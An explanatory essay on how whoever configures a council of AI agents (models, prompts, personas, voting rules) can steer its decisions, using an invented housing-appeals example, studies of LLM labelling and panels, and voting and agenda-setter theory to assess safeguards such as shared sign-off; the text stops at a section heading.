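# Mechanisms That Bind the Designer of an AI Decision Council

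## What an AI decision council is and what its designer decides

An AI decision council is a set of AI agents whose separate judgments a program combines into one decision, usually by a vote. Researchers built many of these groups to answer test questions, where several language models together often do better than one. Tillmann (2025) attributes this gain mainly to the agents' different perspectives and the feedback they give one another, in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*. Councils have since moved closer to judging people. In October 2025, three chatbots served as the jury in a mock robbery trial.

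The designer of an AI decision council is the person or body that sets it up. The designer picks the agents, writes their instructions, decides what they read and sets the rule for counting their votes. Any of these choices can influence the result, even if the designer doesn't vote. People who rely on the council's decisions therefore need ways to prevent the designer from using these choices to get a preferred result, and to check that the designer hasn't done so.

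### How a council runs

A language model is a program that takes in some text, computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, chooses one, and repeats. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program almost always chooses the most probable word. At higher settings it chooses less probable words more often, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

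A technical standard quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". In a council, "agent" has a narrower meaning. It is a language model with its own instructions and settings, and its only action that counts is its judgment on the case. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before any question. In the software framework that *MALLM* (2025) presents, for example, the system prompt gives each agent a role and a description of it, and a separate message contains the task, the candidate answers and the voting instructions.

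A run starts with a question. Each agent answers it separately, and in some designs the agents then read one another's answers and revise their own. At the end, either a program counts votes or another model, acting as chair or judge, reads everything and writes the conclusion.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a small program of the second kind, called LLM Council, in November 2025. According to the description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the program sends a user's question to models from several companies, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. The rankings alone don't determine that response, because the chairman writes it. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a feature of Microsoft's Copilot research assistant, also named Council, in which an Anthropic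 model and an OpenAI model each write a full report and a judge model summarizes where the two agree and differ. This is not quite a council in the sense used here, because the user gets both reports and decides alone, although a hurried user may read only the summary.

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a council that reached a verdict. Law students at the University of North Carolina argued the case of a fictional 17-year-old accused of helping in a robbery, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received the testimony as text. At first ChatGPT leaned toward conviction, Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok said it was "torn". After several rounds of discussion, all three favored acquittal. Counting the first answers would have produced no verdict, so the choice to let the jurors talk probably mattered. The designer, law professor Joseph Kennedy, also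 presided as judge and drew the facts from a real case, which Kennedy had lost as the defense lawyer. The law school's account includes no prompts, settings or count of rehearsals, so an outsider can't check whether Kennedy steered the mock verdict, though nothing suggests this and Kennedy opposes using AI models as jurors in criminal cases.

### What the designer decides

An invented example makes the choices easier to follow. A housing authority turns down some of the people who apply for its priority list, and some of them appeal. The authority sends these appeals to a council of five agents. Each agent reads the file and votes to grant the appeal, refuse it, or send it back to the caseworker for a fresh look. The head of appeals set the council up and is its designer. Roughly in the order in which they arise, these are the choices the head of appeals has to make:

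1. Which cases go to the council. The authority might keep some appeals for human officers. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe the same choice in Dutch income tax, where a computer decided about 90% of 11 million yearly returns and built-in fraud-risk rules picked out the rest for officials.
2. How the question is worded. "Has the applicant shown an urgent need?" puts the burden on the applicant. "Was the refusal justified?" puts it on the authority.
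3. Which models fill the five seats, and at what temperature they run.
4. Which personas and prompts the agents get. One agent might play a housing lawyer and another a budget officer. In the problem-solving systems that Tillmann reviewed, designers usually write these profiles themselves.
5. What documents the agents see: the whole file, or a summary that somebody wrote, with or without the doctor's letter.
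6. Whether the agents speak to one another, in what order, and for how many rounds.
7. The aggregation rule, which turns the votes into one decision.
8. What happens after a tie, or when an agent returns no usable vote. Strictly this belongs to the aggregation rule, but designers can easily leave it unwritten.
9. Who may run the case again, or override the result.

One complete set of these choices, full enough for a stranger to run the council again, is a configuration.

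The seventh and eighth items need some arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for a weighted vote. If agent *i* carries the weight $w_i$ and votes for the outcome $v_i$, the total for any outcome *d* is

$$T(d) = \sum_{i \,:\, v_i = d} w_i$$

For each possible outcome *d*, the program adds up the weights of the agents that chose it, and the outcome with the largest total wins. With equal weights, the most common answer wins. Suppose that on one appeal two agents vote to grant, two to refuse and one to send it back. The same votes can produce different results depending on the designer's rule. Equal weights give a tie between granting and refusing. If the designer has given one of the refusing agents a weight of 1.5 for its better track record, the appeal fails by 2.5 to 2. If the rule requires three votes out of five, there is no decision.

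Tillmann's review repeats the common advice to use an odd number of agents to avoid recurring ties. That works for two outcomes, but the housing council has three. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten different models each proposed a legal rule and then voted for one of the proposals, and 30 of 120 rounds ended undecided. Votes could scatter more widely over up to ten proposals than the housing council's five votes can over three outcomes, so the housing authority should expect deadlocks less often, but still expect some.

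Someone must also decide in advance how the program handles unusable votes. Under one of the *MALLM* voting prompts, each agent must spread ten points over the candidate answers and reply only in a fixed data format. If an agent replies in prose instead, the program may prompt it again, drop the vote or count it as an abstention.

When a chairing model replaces the vote count, its prompt replaces the counting formula. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) lists five system prompts for the agent that draws a group's conclusion. One includes the instruction to "gather and integrate the perspectives of all agents", and another to "evaluate all agent responses". A chair following the first instruction has reason to report the majority view, while one following the second could side with a lone dissenter.

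### Why somebody has to choose

It would be tempting to conclude that the designer should have no freedom at all. There are decent reasons against that.

The first is expertise. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) used seven sets of test questions to compare three families of rules, which were consensus, where the agents talk until they agree; voting; and a judge who picks the best answer. Consensus did better on questions that call for knowledge, while voting and judging did better on questions that call for logic. A housing appeal calls for some of both, so a sensible choice requires somebody who knows such results and knows housing. There is also no neutral rule to use by default. Tillmann points to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result in voting theory, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more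 options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once, so someone must pick which condition to give up.

Someone must also be able to correct a council's faults. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe what happened when the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990. Before then, a prosecutor could reduce a driver's fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards the law no longer allowed this, and the agency that collected the fines had no way to do it. Similarly, if a housing council's prompt were badly worded and nobody were entitled to correct it, the council would repeat the same mistake on every appeal.

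The models themselves do not stay current for long. Kaesberg ran the experiments on Meta's Llama 3 models, but Meta had released Llama 3.1 by the time the thesis was finished, and Kaesberg recommended the newer version for later work. Companies also withdraw old models, so an authority that fixed its five models permanently would eventually lose at least one of them.

So a workable constraint has to leave room for these uses and still stop the designer from reaching into a particular case unseen.

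### Hidden discretion, and a test for it

Discretion is the freedom to choose within the rules, and designers of public administration systems had it well before AI agents existed. Bovens and Zouridis trace how this happened in the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once judged each application personally, and not always well. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. From 1986 a computer made the decisions without any input from officials, which ended their discretion. But the people who turned the statute into software had to decide what its vague terms meant, and their interpretation applied to every student. An administrative court rejected their interpretation on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis raised this "discretionary power of designers" as a new issue, and asked who checks the developers and to whom they answer.

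Hidden discretion is the power to change a decision through the configuration in a way others cannot see. It can be hidden unintentionally. In case studies of Dutch child benefits and income tax, Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules had become so entangled with old software that even the IT experts could not isolate them.

Constraints on discretion can also move it elsewhere. In the United States, the Federal Sentencing Guidelines narrowed the discretion of judges. *The Arc of the Pendulum* (Stith, 2008) recounts that early scholarship on the guidelines examined the authority that passed from judges to the Sentencing Commission, while later studies examined the discretion that passed from judges to prosecutors. Discretion can therefore move to an earlier step, before there is any defendant, or to another person working on the same case. *Displaced Discretion* (Vance and Oleson,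 2014) calls this effect "hydraulic displacement" and notes that critics often assert it but that empirical evidence is scarce. It is therefore something to check for in each design rather than assume.

The test of a constraint is whether anyone can still change the result of a known case once it is in place and, if so, who can and whether others would see them do it. It matters that the case is known because a head of appeals who rewrites a prompt without knowing which appeals will come is making policy for all applicants, perhaps bad policy, while one who rewrites it with a particular applicant's file open is deciding that applicant's appeal.

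Suppose the head of appeals has been breaking ties in private. If the authority adopts a standing rule that every tie goes to the applicant, the constraint removes the discretion. If the head still breaks ties but has to publish each decision the same day, with the votes, the constraint exposes the discretion. This helps only if somebody reads the notices and has the standing to object, as the Dutch court did over travel expenses. If the authority hands ties to the software supplier, which settles them in code that nobody else can read, the constraint relocates the discretion to the supplier. Discretion is also relocated if the tie rule is fixed but a clerk can quietly decide which appeals reach the council, because that choice can produce the same result at an earlier step. If the head can still break ties in private despite the new rule, the constraint has done nothing.

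Whether a mechanism binds the designer has to be tested separately for each of the nine design choices. For example, the rule that ties go to the applicant still leaves the head of appeals free to steer decisions through the prompts or the documents.

Four proposals for binding the designer recur, listed here in roughly the order an authority would apply them. Under shared control, several parties with different interests, such as the authority and a tenants' association, must agree to a configuration before it takes effect. Under rules fixed in advance, the authority settles and publishes the configuration before anyone knows which cases the council will decide. Under sortition, the agents that sit on each appeal are chosen by lot, much as the blockchain network GenLayer draws the validators that run its AI models. Published prompts let applicants and their lawyers read the instructions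 that the agents received. None of these is of much use unless someone can verify that the council that ran is the one the authority described.

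## Measuring how far the designer's choices can change the result

Before binding the head of appeals, the housing authority should find out how much the choice of council configuration can change the results of appeals. If every sensible configuration refuses a particular appeal, the head of appeals has no real power over it. If half of them refuse it and half grant it, whoever picks the configuration decides the appeal. Most appeals probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the authority can measure where each one falls.

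### Risk and feasibility

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) develops suitable measures for a related problem. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance to mark which tweets are hostile, and then run statistics on the labels. Each researcher's choice of model, prompt and settings can change the conclusion.

Let Φ be the set of all reasonable configurations and φ one of them. Let $\hat\theta(\phi)$ be the conclusion that φ leads to, and $\theta^*$ the correct one. The risk is the chance that a configuration picked at random from Φ gives a wrong conclusion:

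$$\text{risk} = \Pr_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\hat\theta(\phi) \neq \theta^*\right]$$

Feasibility concerns one particular wrong conclusion, θ′, that somebody would like to reach. It equals 1 if at least one configuration in Φ produces θ′, and 0 if none does:

$$F(\theta') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat\theta(\phi) = \theta' \text{ for some } \phi \in \Phi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Risk applies to an honest researcher who picks a configuration without looking at the results, and feasibility applies to a dishonest one who keeps trying configurations until one gives the desired result. The two measures can differ greatly. If one configuration in a hundred gives the wrong conclusion, the honest researcher has a 1% chance of reaching it, while the dishonest one is certain to find it by trying all hundred.

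Both measures also apply to a council, with one change. People often disagree about the correct answer to a housing appeal, so there may be no $\theta^*$ to compare with. The authority can still calculate, for each appeal, the share of configurations that lead the council to grant it, refuse it or send it back. The result somebody wants is feasible whenever *e*, the share of configurations that produce it, is above zero.

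The measurement depends heavily on which configurations Φ includes. For a council, the natural choice is the acceptable set, which contains all the configurations that observers would have accepted as reasonable if someone had proposed them. A prompt that orders the agents to refuse is outside this set, since anyone who read it would object, so the configurations to worry about are the ones that look reasonable. Baumann and colleagues took models and prompts from earlier research where they could, and checked by hand the paraphrases they added. A housing authority has no such literature, so it would have to ask people such as caseworkers and the tenants' association what they would accept, and their answers may well differ. The head of appeals has an interest in a narrow set, because leaving configurations out can lower the measured feasibility but never raise it.

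### What the labelling experiment found

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and ran 18 models on them with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 simple hypotheses about whether two groups of texts differ, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once on human labels and again on the labels from each configuration of model and prompt. They counted a result as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a difference in the opposite direction.

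The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The feasibility figures were much worse. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one configuration produced a false difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where they did show a difference, some configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Some configuration almost always gave the correct conclusion too, so the same texts could support opposite claims depending on who chose the configuration.

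Part of this comes from weak models that a careful observer would reject. The next table shows the share of hypotheses for which each wrong conclusion remained feasible as Baumann and colleagues narrowed the choice.

| Configurations allowed | False difference | Real difference hidden | Real difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.3% |
| Seven best models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
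| Seven best models, two prompts must agree | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
| Seven best models, two models must agree | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

Dropping the weak models eliminated most reversals, but the other two errors remained feasible in about two-thirds of cases. Requiring a second configuration to agree reduced feasibility by only another five to eleven percentage points. Confirming a result with a second model is a fairly weak safeguard if the designer also picks that model.

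The choice of prompt can change individual decisions even when it has little effect on the average error rate. In the same study, Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion, and prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variance that the regression explained. But the regression covered only two features of a prompt (whether it included worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief), and it estimated their average effect over all hypotheses. Suppose prompt A gives the wrong decision on 10 appeals out of 100, and prompt B gives it on a different 10. Each prompt is wrong 10% of the time, so knowing which one ran doesn't help predict an error. Yet a designer who picks the prompt after reading an appeal's file can get a wrong decision on any of those 20 appeals.

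The regression did not include individual paraphrases as predictors. Their effect is partly in the 85% of the variance it left unexplained, and partly in the accuracy score, which differed by more than ten points on average between a model's best and worst prompt. A dishonest designer can therefore still change the result a lot by choosing between prompts, even though adding examples or detail to a prompt gives an honest designer little extra safety.

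These percentages describe text labelling and do not transfer to councils. In the experiment, a single model labelled hundreds or thousands of texts, and a statistical test turned the labels into a yes or no at a sharp threshold. Errors were most common close to that threshold. A council instead reads one file and votes. Voting may make the result steadier, since the errors of five agents can partly cancel out if the models don't share them. A council also gives the designer choices that the researchers didn't have, such as the personas and the aggregation rule.

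The 94.4% was also measured on models from 2024 and 2025. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, but they measured how much the labels changed and did not repeat the feasibility test. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. The designs used the same definitions but differed in things like whether the model saw tweets singly or in sixes, and whether it had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Showing the tweets in sixes raised the share for three models and lowered it for four, so an observer couldn't have predicted the direction of the effect from the design alone.

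Reiter and colleagues also ran every combination three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, runs of the same combination typically agreed at 0.91, while two designs for the same model agreed at 0.76. An overseer who reruns the head of appeals' configuration and gets the same decision therefore learns that the configuration is stable, but not what a different reasonable configuration would have decided. People's labels also depend on the task design, but in the closest comparison available, the spread was 1.4 to 1.9 times as large for the models.

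The choice of model can change the size of an estimated effect without changing its direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment on argumentative writing in science, using eight models in turn to do the scoring. The estimated effect ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, so someone choosing the scorer from among these eight could have doubled the estimate but could not have made it negative.

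### Evidence from panels

Experiments with several agents come closer to a council. In the comparison of decision protocols described earlier, Kaesberg also varied what the agents knew when they voted, for example by adding confidence scores, and found that this hardly changed how many questions the group got right. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed similar details but looked at which agent's answer won. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and then voted on them. When the voters could see which model had written each answer, ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, and GPT-5's answer won 40.9% of the time instead of 29.8%. When the voters could instead see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%.

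The two studies used different models, so they can't be compared cleanly, but their results need not conflict. A change in the voting procedure can leave the total score about the same and still change the winner on individual questions. An applicant cares about the decision on their own application, not the council's average score. Observers would also accept either setting, because showing names looks transparent and hiding them looks impartial.

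If a chairing agent writes the decision, the length of the arguments is another such detail. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, one of five advisers argued for a wrong answer, and the deciding agent's accuracy fell as that adviser's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Still, a designer who lets the budget officer write at length and holds the housing lawyer to a sentence may be tilting the decision toward the budget officer's view.

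Choosing the personas seems the most obvious way to steer a council, but the best-known demonstration is more ambiguous than its summary suggests. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a system from the Uehiro Oxford Institute in which six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, debate a moral problem and then vote by secret ballot. The personas had to choose one of four policies for allocating 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Zohny ran the debate with two panels. A disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist sat on both. The other two seats went to a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and to a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser in the second.

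Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two. It ranks patients by prognosis, settles ties with a weighted lottery, and never takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But three of the four personas that sat on both panels changed their votes (the paper's abstract says four). In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted to allow withdrawal. Both joined the majority in the second, after the legal adviser argued that withdrawal might be unlawful. The virtue ethicist left the majority for a stricter policy. If all four had voted as before, the chosen policy would have received only three of the six votes in the second debate.

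Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome. The experiment shows this for the arguments and alliances, but not for the decision. Even the changed votes are weak evidence, because each panel debated only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and some personas might have switched votes in a second run with the same panel.

ADEPT's files show less obvious ways to steer the result. Each persona has a list of "forbidden moves", which are lines of argument it should avoid, and a list of criteria for its decision. Whoever writes these lists can all but rule out a policy for that persona before the debate starts. The choice of policies on the ballot also limits the result. The nurse proposed a blended protocol and the disability-rights advocate wanted a lottery as the main method, but nobody could vote for either because neither was among the four policies. In the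 Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny lists "choice of personas drives everything" as one of the system's limitations. The two debates don't show that personas drive everything, but they do give an authority good reason to measure the effect of its own.

### Five ballots and three decisions

The aggregation rule needs no experiment, because arithmetic is enough. Suppose the five agents on the housing council rank the three outcomes instead of naming one:

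- Two agents rank grant first, then send back, then refuse.
- Two agents rank refuse first, then send back, then grant.
- One agent ranks send back first, then grant, then refuse.

Plurality counts only first choices. As in the earlier example, these are tied between granting and refusing the appeal, so the tie-break decides. If the tie-break rule keeps the original decision, the council refuses the appeal.

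In a runoff, the outcome that the fewest agents rank first drops out, and those agents' votes go to their next choice. Here the send-back option drops out, the fifth agent's vote goes to granting, and the council grants the appeal by three votes to two.

The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Granting gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5 points, refusing gets 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and sending back gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the council sends the case back.

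Pairwise comparison puts the outcomes to a vote two at a time. Sending the case back beats granting it by three to two, because the two agents who want to refuse prefer sending it back to granting it. Sending it back also beats refusing by three to two, because the two agents who want to grant prefer it to refusing. The council therefore sends the case back under this rule too.

| Rule | Grant | Send back | Refuse | Decision |
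|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 2 | Tie, so the tie-break decides |
| Runoff | 3 | out | 2 | Grant |
| Borda count | 5 | 6 | 4 | Send back |
| Pairwise comparison | beats refuse | beats both | loses to both | Send back |

So the same five opinions can give the applicant any of the three decisions, depending on which of the four rules is used. All four rules have respectable defenders, and observers would have accepted any of them in advance. If the head of appeals picks the rule after seeing the rankings, the agents' opinions no longer decide the case.

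The rules' results differ less when the agents agree more. If three of the five agents share a first choice, plurality, the runoff and pairwise comparison must all select it, but the Borda count might not. For example, suppose three agents rank the options grant, send back, refuse, and the other two rank them send back, refuse, grant. Sending back then wins the Borda count by seven points to six, even though a majority ranked grant first.

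Missing votes have a similar effect. Suppose one of the two agents that favour granting returns something the program can't read, so the program drops its ballot. Refusing now leads under plurality by two votes to one, with no tie to break. Kaesberg describes a study of a citizen task force on public housing in which some members disrupted a two-thirds voting rule by staying away. An AI agent won't stay away on purpose, but a designer can cause its votes to be dropped by setting a strict format requirement that its model often fails.

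### How many tries a designer needs

A designer who can only guess which configuration will give the wanted result gains little from the power to choose. That power becomes useful when the designer can run private trials, testing configurations in secret before proposing one. Cryptographers have the same worry about elliptic-curve standards, because whoever wrote a standard could have tried many innocent-looking constants before publishing one.

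Let *e* again be the share of the acceptable set that gives the wanted result on a known appeal. One configuration picked at random fails to give it with probability 1 − *e*. If the trials are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability $(1-e)^N$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-e)^N$$

If one in ten acceptable configurations refuses the appeal, an honest designer who picks one at random will get a refusal 10% of the time. A designer who privately tries 20 configurations will find at least one refusal with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With 29 tries, the probability exceeds 95%. Even if only one configuration in a hundred refuses, a designer who tries 20 will find a refusal about 18% of the time.

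These trials cost very little. Baumann and colleagues paid about 520 dollars in fees to have two GPT-4o models label some 145,000 texts under several prompts, and running a five-agent council 20 times on one file produces only a hundred answers. Nobody could secretly convene 20 panels of human officers on the same appeal. Once the five agents' rankings are recorded, the head of appeals can also try every voting rule on them in a minute, without running the council again.

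The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the 20 configurations consist of four models with five paraphrases each, and only the model affects the result. Then the designer has effectively made four trials, and the chance of success falls from 88% to 34%. If all 20 configurations always agree, the chance is *e*, or 10%.

The labelling experiment gives a rough idea of how strong this effect can be. For the seven best models, a randomly chosen configuration produced a false difference about 27% of the time. Seven models and at least five prompts gave roughly 35 configurations to try. If these had been independent, at least one would have produced a false difference almost every time. The actual figure was 69.7%, about what four independent trials would give. The result for reversals is similar. Their average risk was just under 5%, so 35 independent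 trials would have produced at least one reversal about 82% of the time. The actual figure was 19.9%, which corresponds to between four and five independent trials.

Differences between cases account for some of that gap. Suppose *e* averages 10% over all appeals, but half the appeals are so clear that no acceptable configuration refuses them, and for the other half *e* is 20%. Twenty independent trials then produce a refusal in about 49% of appeals, rather than the 88% expected if *e* were 10% for every appeal, because the designer almost always gets a refusal in the doubtful appeals and never in the clear ones. An authority that publishes only an average therefore hides which applicants the designer's choices can affect.

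Dependence can also help the designer. A designer who deliberately tries dissimilar configurations wastes fewer trials on near-copies. If no two configurations would succeed on the same appeal, the chance of success rises to *N* times *e*, up to 100%, so ten trials at 10% each would guarantee success. A designer who notices that one persona pushes toward refusal can also keep it and vary the others, so the choices no longer resemble random picks.

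Plain reruns fit the formula best, since each run at a temperature above zero is an independent sample. If a configuration refuses an appeal one time in ten, a head of appeals who can run it 20 times without changing the prompt or telling anyone has the full 88% chance of getting at least one refusal.

### Measuring a council before it opens

The housing authority could estimate all this from appeals that it has already closed. It would draw configurations at random from the acceptable set, run each on the same old files, and record how often the council granted, refused or sent back each appeal. It should run each configuration several times to separate the configuration's effect from chance. Files that get the same result under every configuration need little protection. On the others, a designer's choices could have changed the result. By changing one design choice at a time, the authority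 can also learn whether the models, the personas or the voting rule affects results most, and so which to bind first.

A sample with no refusals is harder to interpret. Suppose the authority draws 100 configurations and none refuses a certain appeal. It can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the acceptable set would refuse. If the true share were 3%, a designer with 100 private trials would find a refusal about 95% of the time. The authority would need about 1,170 configurations without a refusal to be equally confident that a designer with only 20 trials has less than a 5% chance of finding one. If the acceptable set is small, an auditor can avoid the problem by rerunning every configuration in it. Otherwise, taking away the designer's private trials is much easier than proving that they would not have found a refusal.

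## Sharing control of the configuration among several parties

An authority can require the head of appeals to get consent from others, such as an ombudsman, the city's auditor and a housing charity, before installing a configuration. This can stop the head from installing one that gave the wanted result in a private trial. The other parties may sign or refuse a finished draft, write part of the configuration themselves, cross options off a list, or choose between rival drafts. Some of these arrangements bind the head much more tightly than others.

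### Signatures and vetoes

Under joint approval, a configuration takes effect once *k* of *n* parties have signed it. Software can enforce this by giving each party a secret digital key for signing and having the program that runs the council load only configurations with *k* valid signatures. The signatures have to cover the whole configuration, including the tie rule, because the head can still change anything they leave out. It also has to be impossible to change the configuration without them. At xAI, somebody bypassed the prompt review in 2025 and changed the instructions of the company's chatbot Grok.

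When *k* equals *n*, every party has a veto. Lowering *k* makes deadlock rarer, but it also makes collusion easier, because any *k* parties acting together can pass whatever they like. The table shows this for five parties. Its last column assumes that each party approves a sound draft with 90% probability, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Parties that must collude to pass a bad draft | Refusals that block a draft | Chance that a sound draft passes |
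|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% |

Parties rarely decide independently whether to refuse to sign, and one with a veto may withhold its signature to win something unrelated. Appeals keep arriving during a deadlock, and the fallback for handling them can matter as much as the number of signatures required.

### What the drafter can still get

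Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled votes on public budgets, such as American school referendums. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget. Voters accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback budget applies. Most voters might prefer some third budget, but they can't vote for it because only the official makes proposals.

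The same thing can happen to a council's signatories. Suppose each configuration is scored from 0 to 1 by the share of doubtful appeals it grants. The head of appeals writes the draft and wants 0.1, but needs the signature of the ombudsman, who wants 0.5 and dislikes deviations in either direction equally. If they don't agree, last year's configuration, which scores 0.8, stays in force. That is 0.3 from the ombudsman's preference, so the ombudsman will accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The head therefore proposes 0.2, the acceptable score closest to 0.1, and the ombudsman signs.

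Now let last year's configuration grant 0.6. The ombudsman accepts only drafts between 0.4 and 0.6, and the head gets 0.4. In general, if the drafter wants *a*, the pivotal party (the one whose signature decides the matter) wants *p*, and the default is *d*, with *a* < *p* < *d*, the result is

$$x = \max(a,\; 2p - d)$$

The further the default lies from what the pivotal party wants, the further the drafter can pull the result in the opposite direction. If the default equals *p*, the drafter can't move the result at all. Joint approval therefore gives much of the designer's power to whoever writes the draft and whoever sets the default. If the head of appeals does both, requiring signatures does little to limit that person's power.

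Romer and Rosenthal's result doesn't require the symmetric preferences of this example. They proved that when the fallback budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that voters approve, and may raise it. Voters can therefore be better off when officials are allowed to levy some tax without voter approval, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

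The equivalent for a housing authority would be a rule that it hears no appeals until all parties have signed. That would press the charity to sign almost anything. A better default is one that the signatories can accept and the head can't change. Romer and Rosenthal describe such a default in Oregon, where the budget a school district could levy without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. Last year's configuration is a reasonable default for a council, but it can stop working when a company withdraws one of the models. The rules should then send appeals to human officers.

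A veto for every party limits the drafter more than a majority rule does. Let the auditor want 0.3, the ombudsman 0.5 and the charity 0.7. The head, who still wants 0.1, gets these results:

| Signatures needed | Default 0.8 | Default 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any two of three | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the default is 0.6, the charity refuses every draft the head would like, so the default stays. This deadlock is harmless if 0.6 is tolerable.

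The table also shows why the head shouldn't pick the signatories. If the head needs only one outside signature and can replace the ombudsman with somebody who wants 0.3, the head can get 0.1 when the default is 0.8. It would be safer for a statute to name the organisations and for each to choose its own representative, although whoever writes the statute would then choose the organisations.

Unequal technical skill may be a bigger problem. In the example, everyone knows where each draft lies on the scale, but for a real council, only someone who has run the draft on actual appeals knows that. A head who has done so can claim that a configuration that grants 0.2 is moderate, and a charity that has only read the prompts may believe it. If signatories can't check such claims, their signatures mainly make the head's choice look respectable. They therefore need the results of every trial the head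 runs, the means to run their own on the same closed appeals, and someone on their side who can interpret the results.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. It covers a single vote in which the drafter knows exactly what the others will accept and the others don't bargain. If there could be another vote, an ombudsman who expects a second draft next month might well refuse 0.2.

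### When the drafter can try again

Further drafts can also help the drafter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied an agenda setter who may propose several times, with each approved proposal becoming the new default, in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. One of their examples fits the housing council. The four possible configurations, W, X, Y and Z, differ in several ways at once, so they can't be placed on a single scale. Z is in force, and a change needs two of the three outside signatures.

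| Party | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Head of appeals | W, X, Y, Z |
| Auditor | Z, W, X, Y |
| Ombudsman | X, Y, Z, W |
| Charity | Y, Z, W, X |

The head first proposes Y, which the ombudsman and the charity prefer to Z, the starting configuration. The head then proposes X, which the auditor and the ombudsman prefer to Y, and finally W, which the auditor and the charity prefer to X. After three rounds the head has its favourite, W, but all three signatories prefer Z to W.

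Ali and colleagues show that signatories fail to avoid this even when they look ahead. The auditor and the charity can work out that if they refuse Y in the first round, the head will still have two rounds left, enough to reach X. If they sign, the process ends at W. Both prefer W to X, so they sign, and the same reasoning holds in the later rounds.

Given enough rounds, the drafter can always get its favourite configuration adopted if every other configuration has an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. In the standard model, where each party has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it, this condition almost always holds when the decision has three or more dimensions. A council's configuration involves nine kinds of choice, so it probably qualifies. If the drafter can also offer side benefits, such as a grant to the charity, the result extends to every voting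 rule that gives nobody a veto, so requiring four signatures out of five would offer no protection.

A veto constrains the head, since the auditor in the example ranks Z first and would refuse every change. Limiting the number of drafts also helps, because with only one round the head gets no further than Y. According to Ali and colleagues, earlier work found that bargaining with no final date severely constrains the setter as well. The setter does best with a moderate number of rounds before a deadline, so signatories should be wary of a head who sets a Friday deadline for the configuration and then circulates one revision after another. They might also insist on voting on the prompts, the models and the voting rule separately, because bundling them gives the head more combinations to exploit.

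These theorems assume that people know one another's preferences and reason perfectly. In practice, both the signatories and the head would make mistakes. Still, the theorems give an authority a good reason to prefer a few real vetoes to a large board that decides by majority.

### Separate hands, strikes and rival drafts

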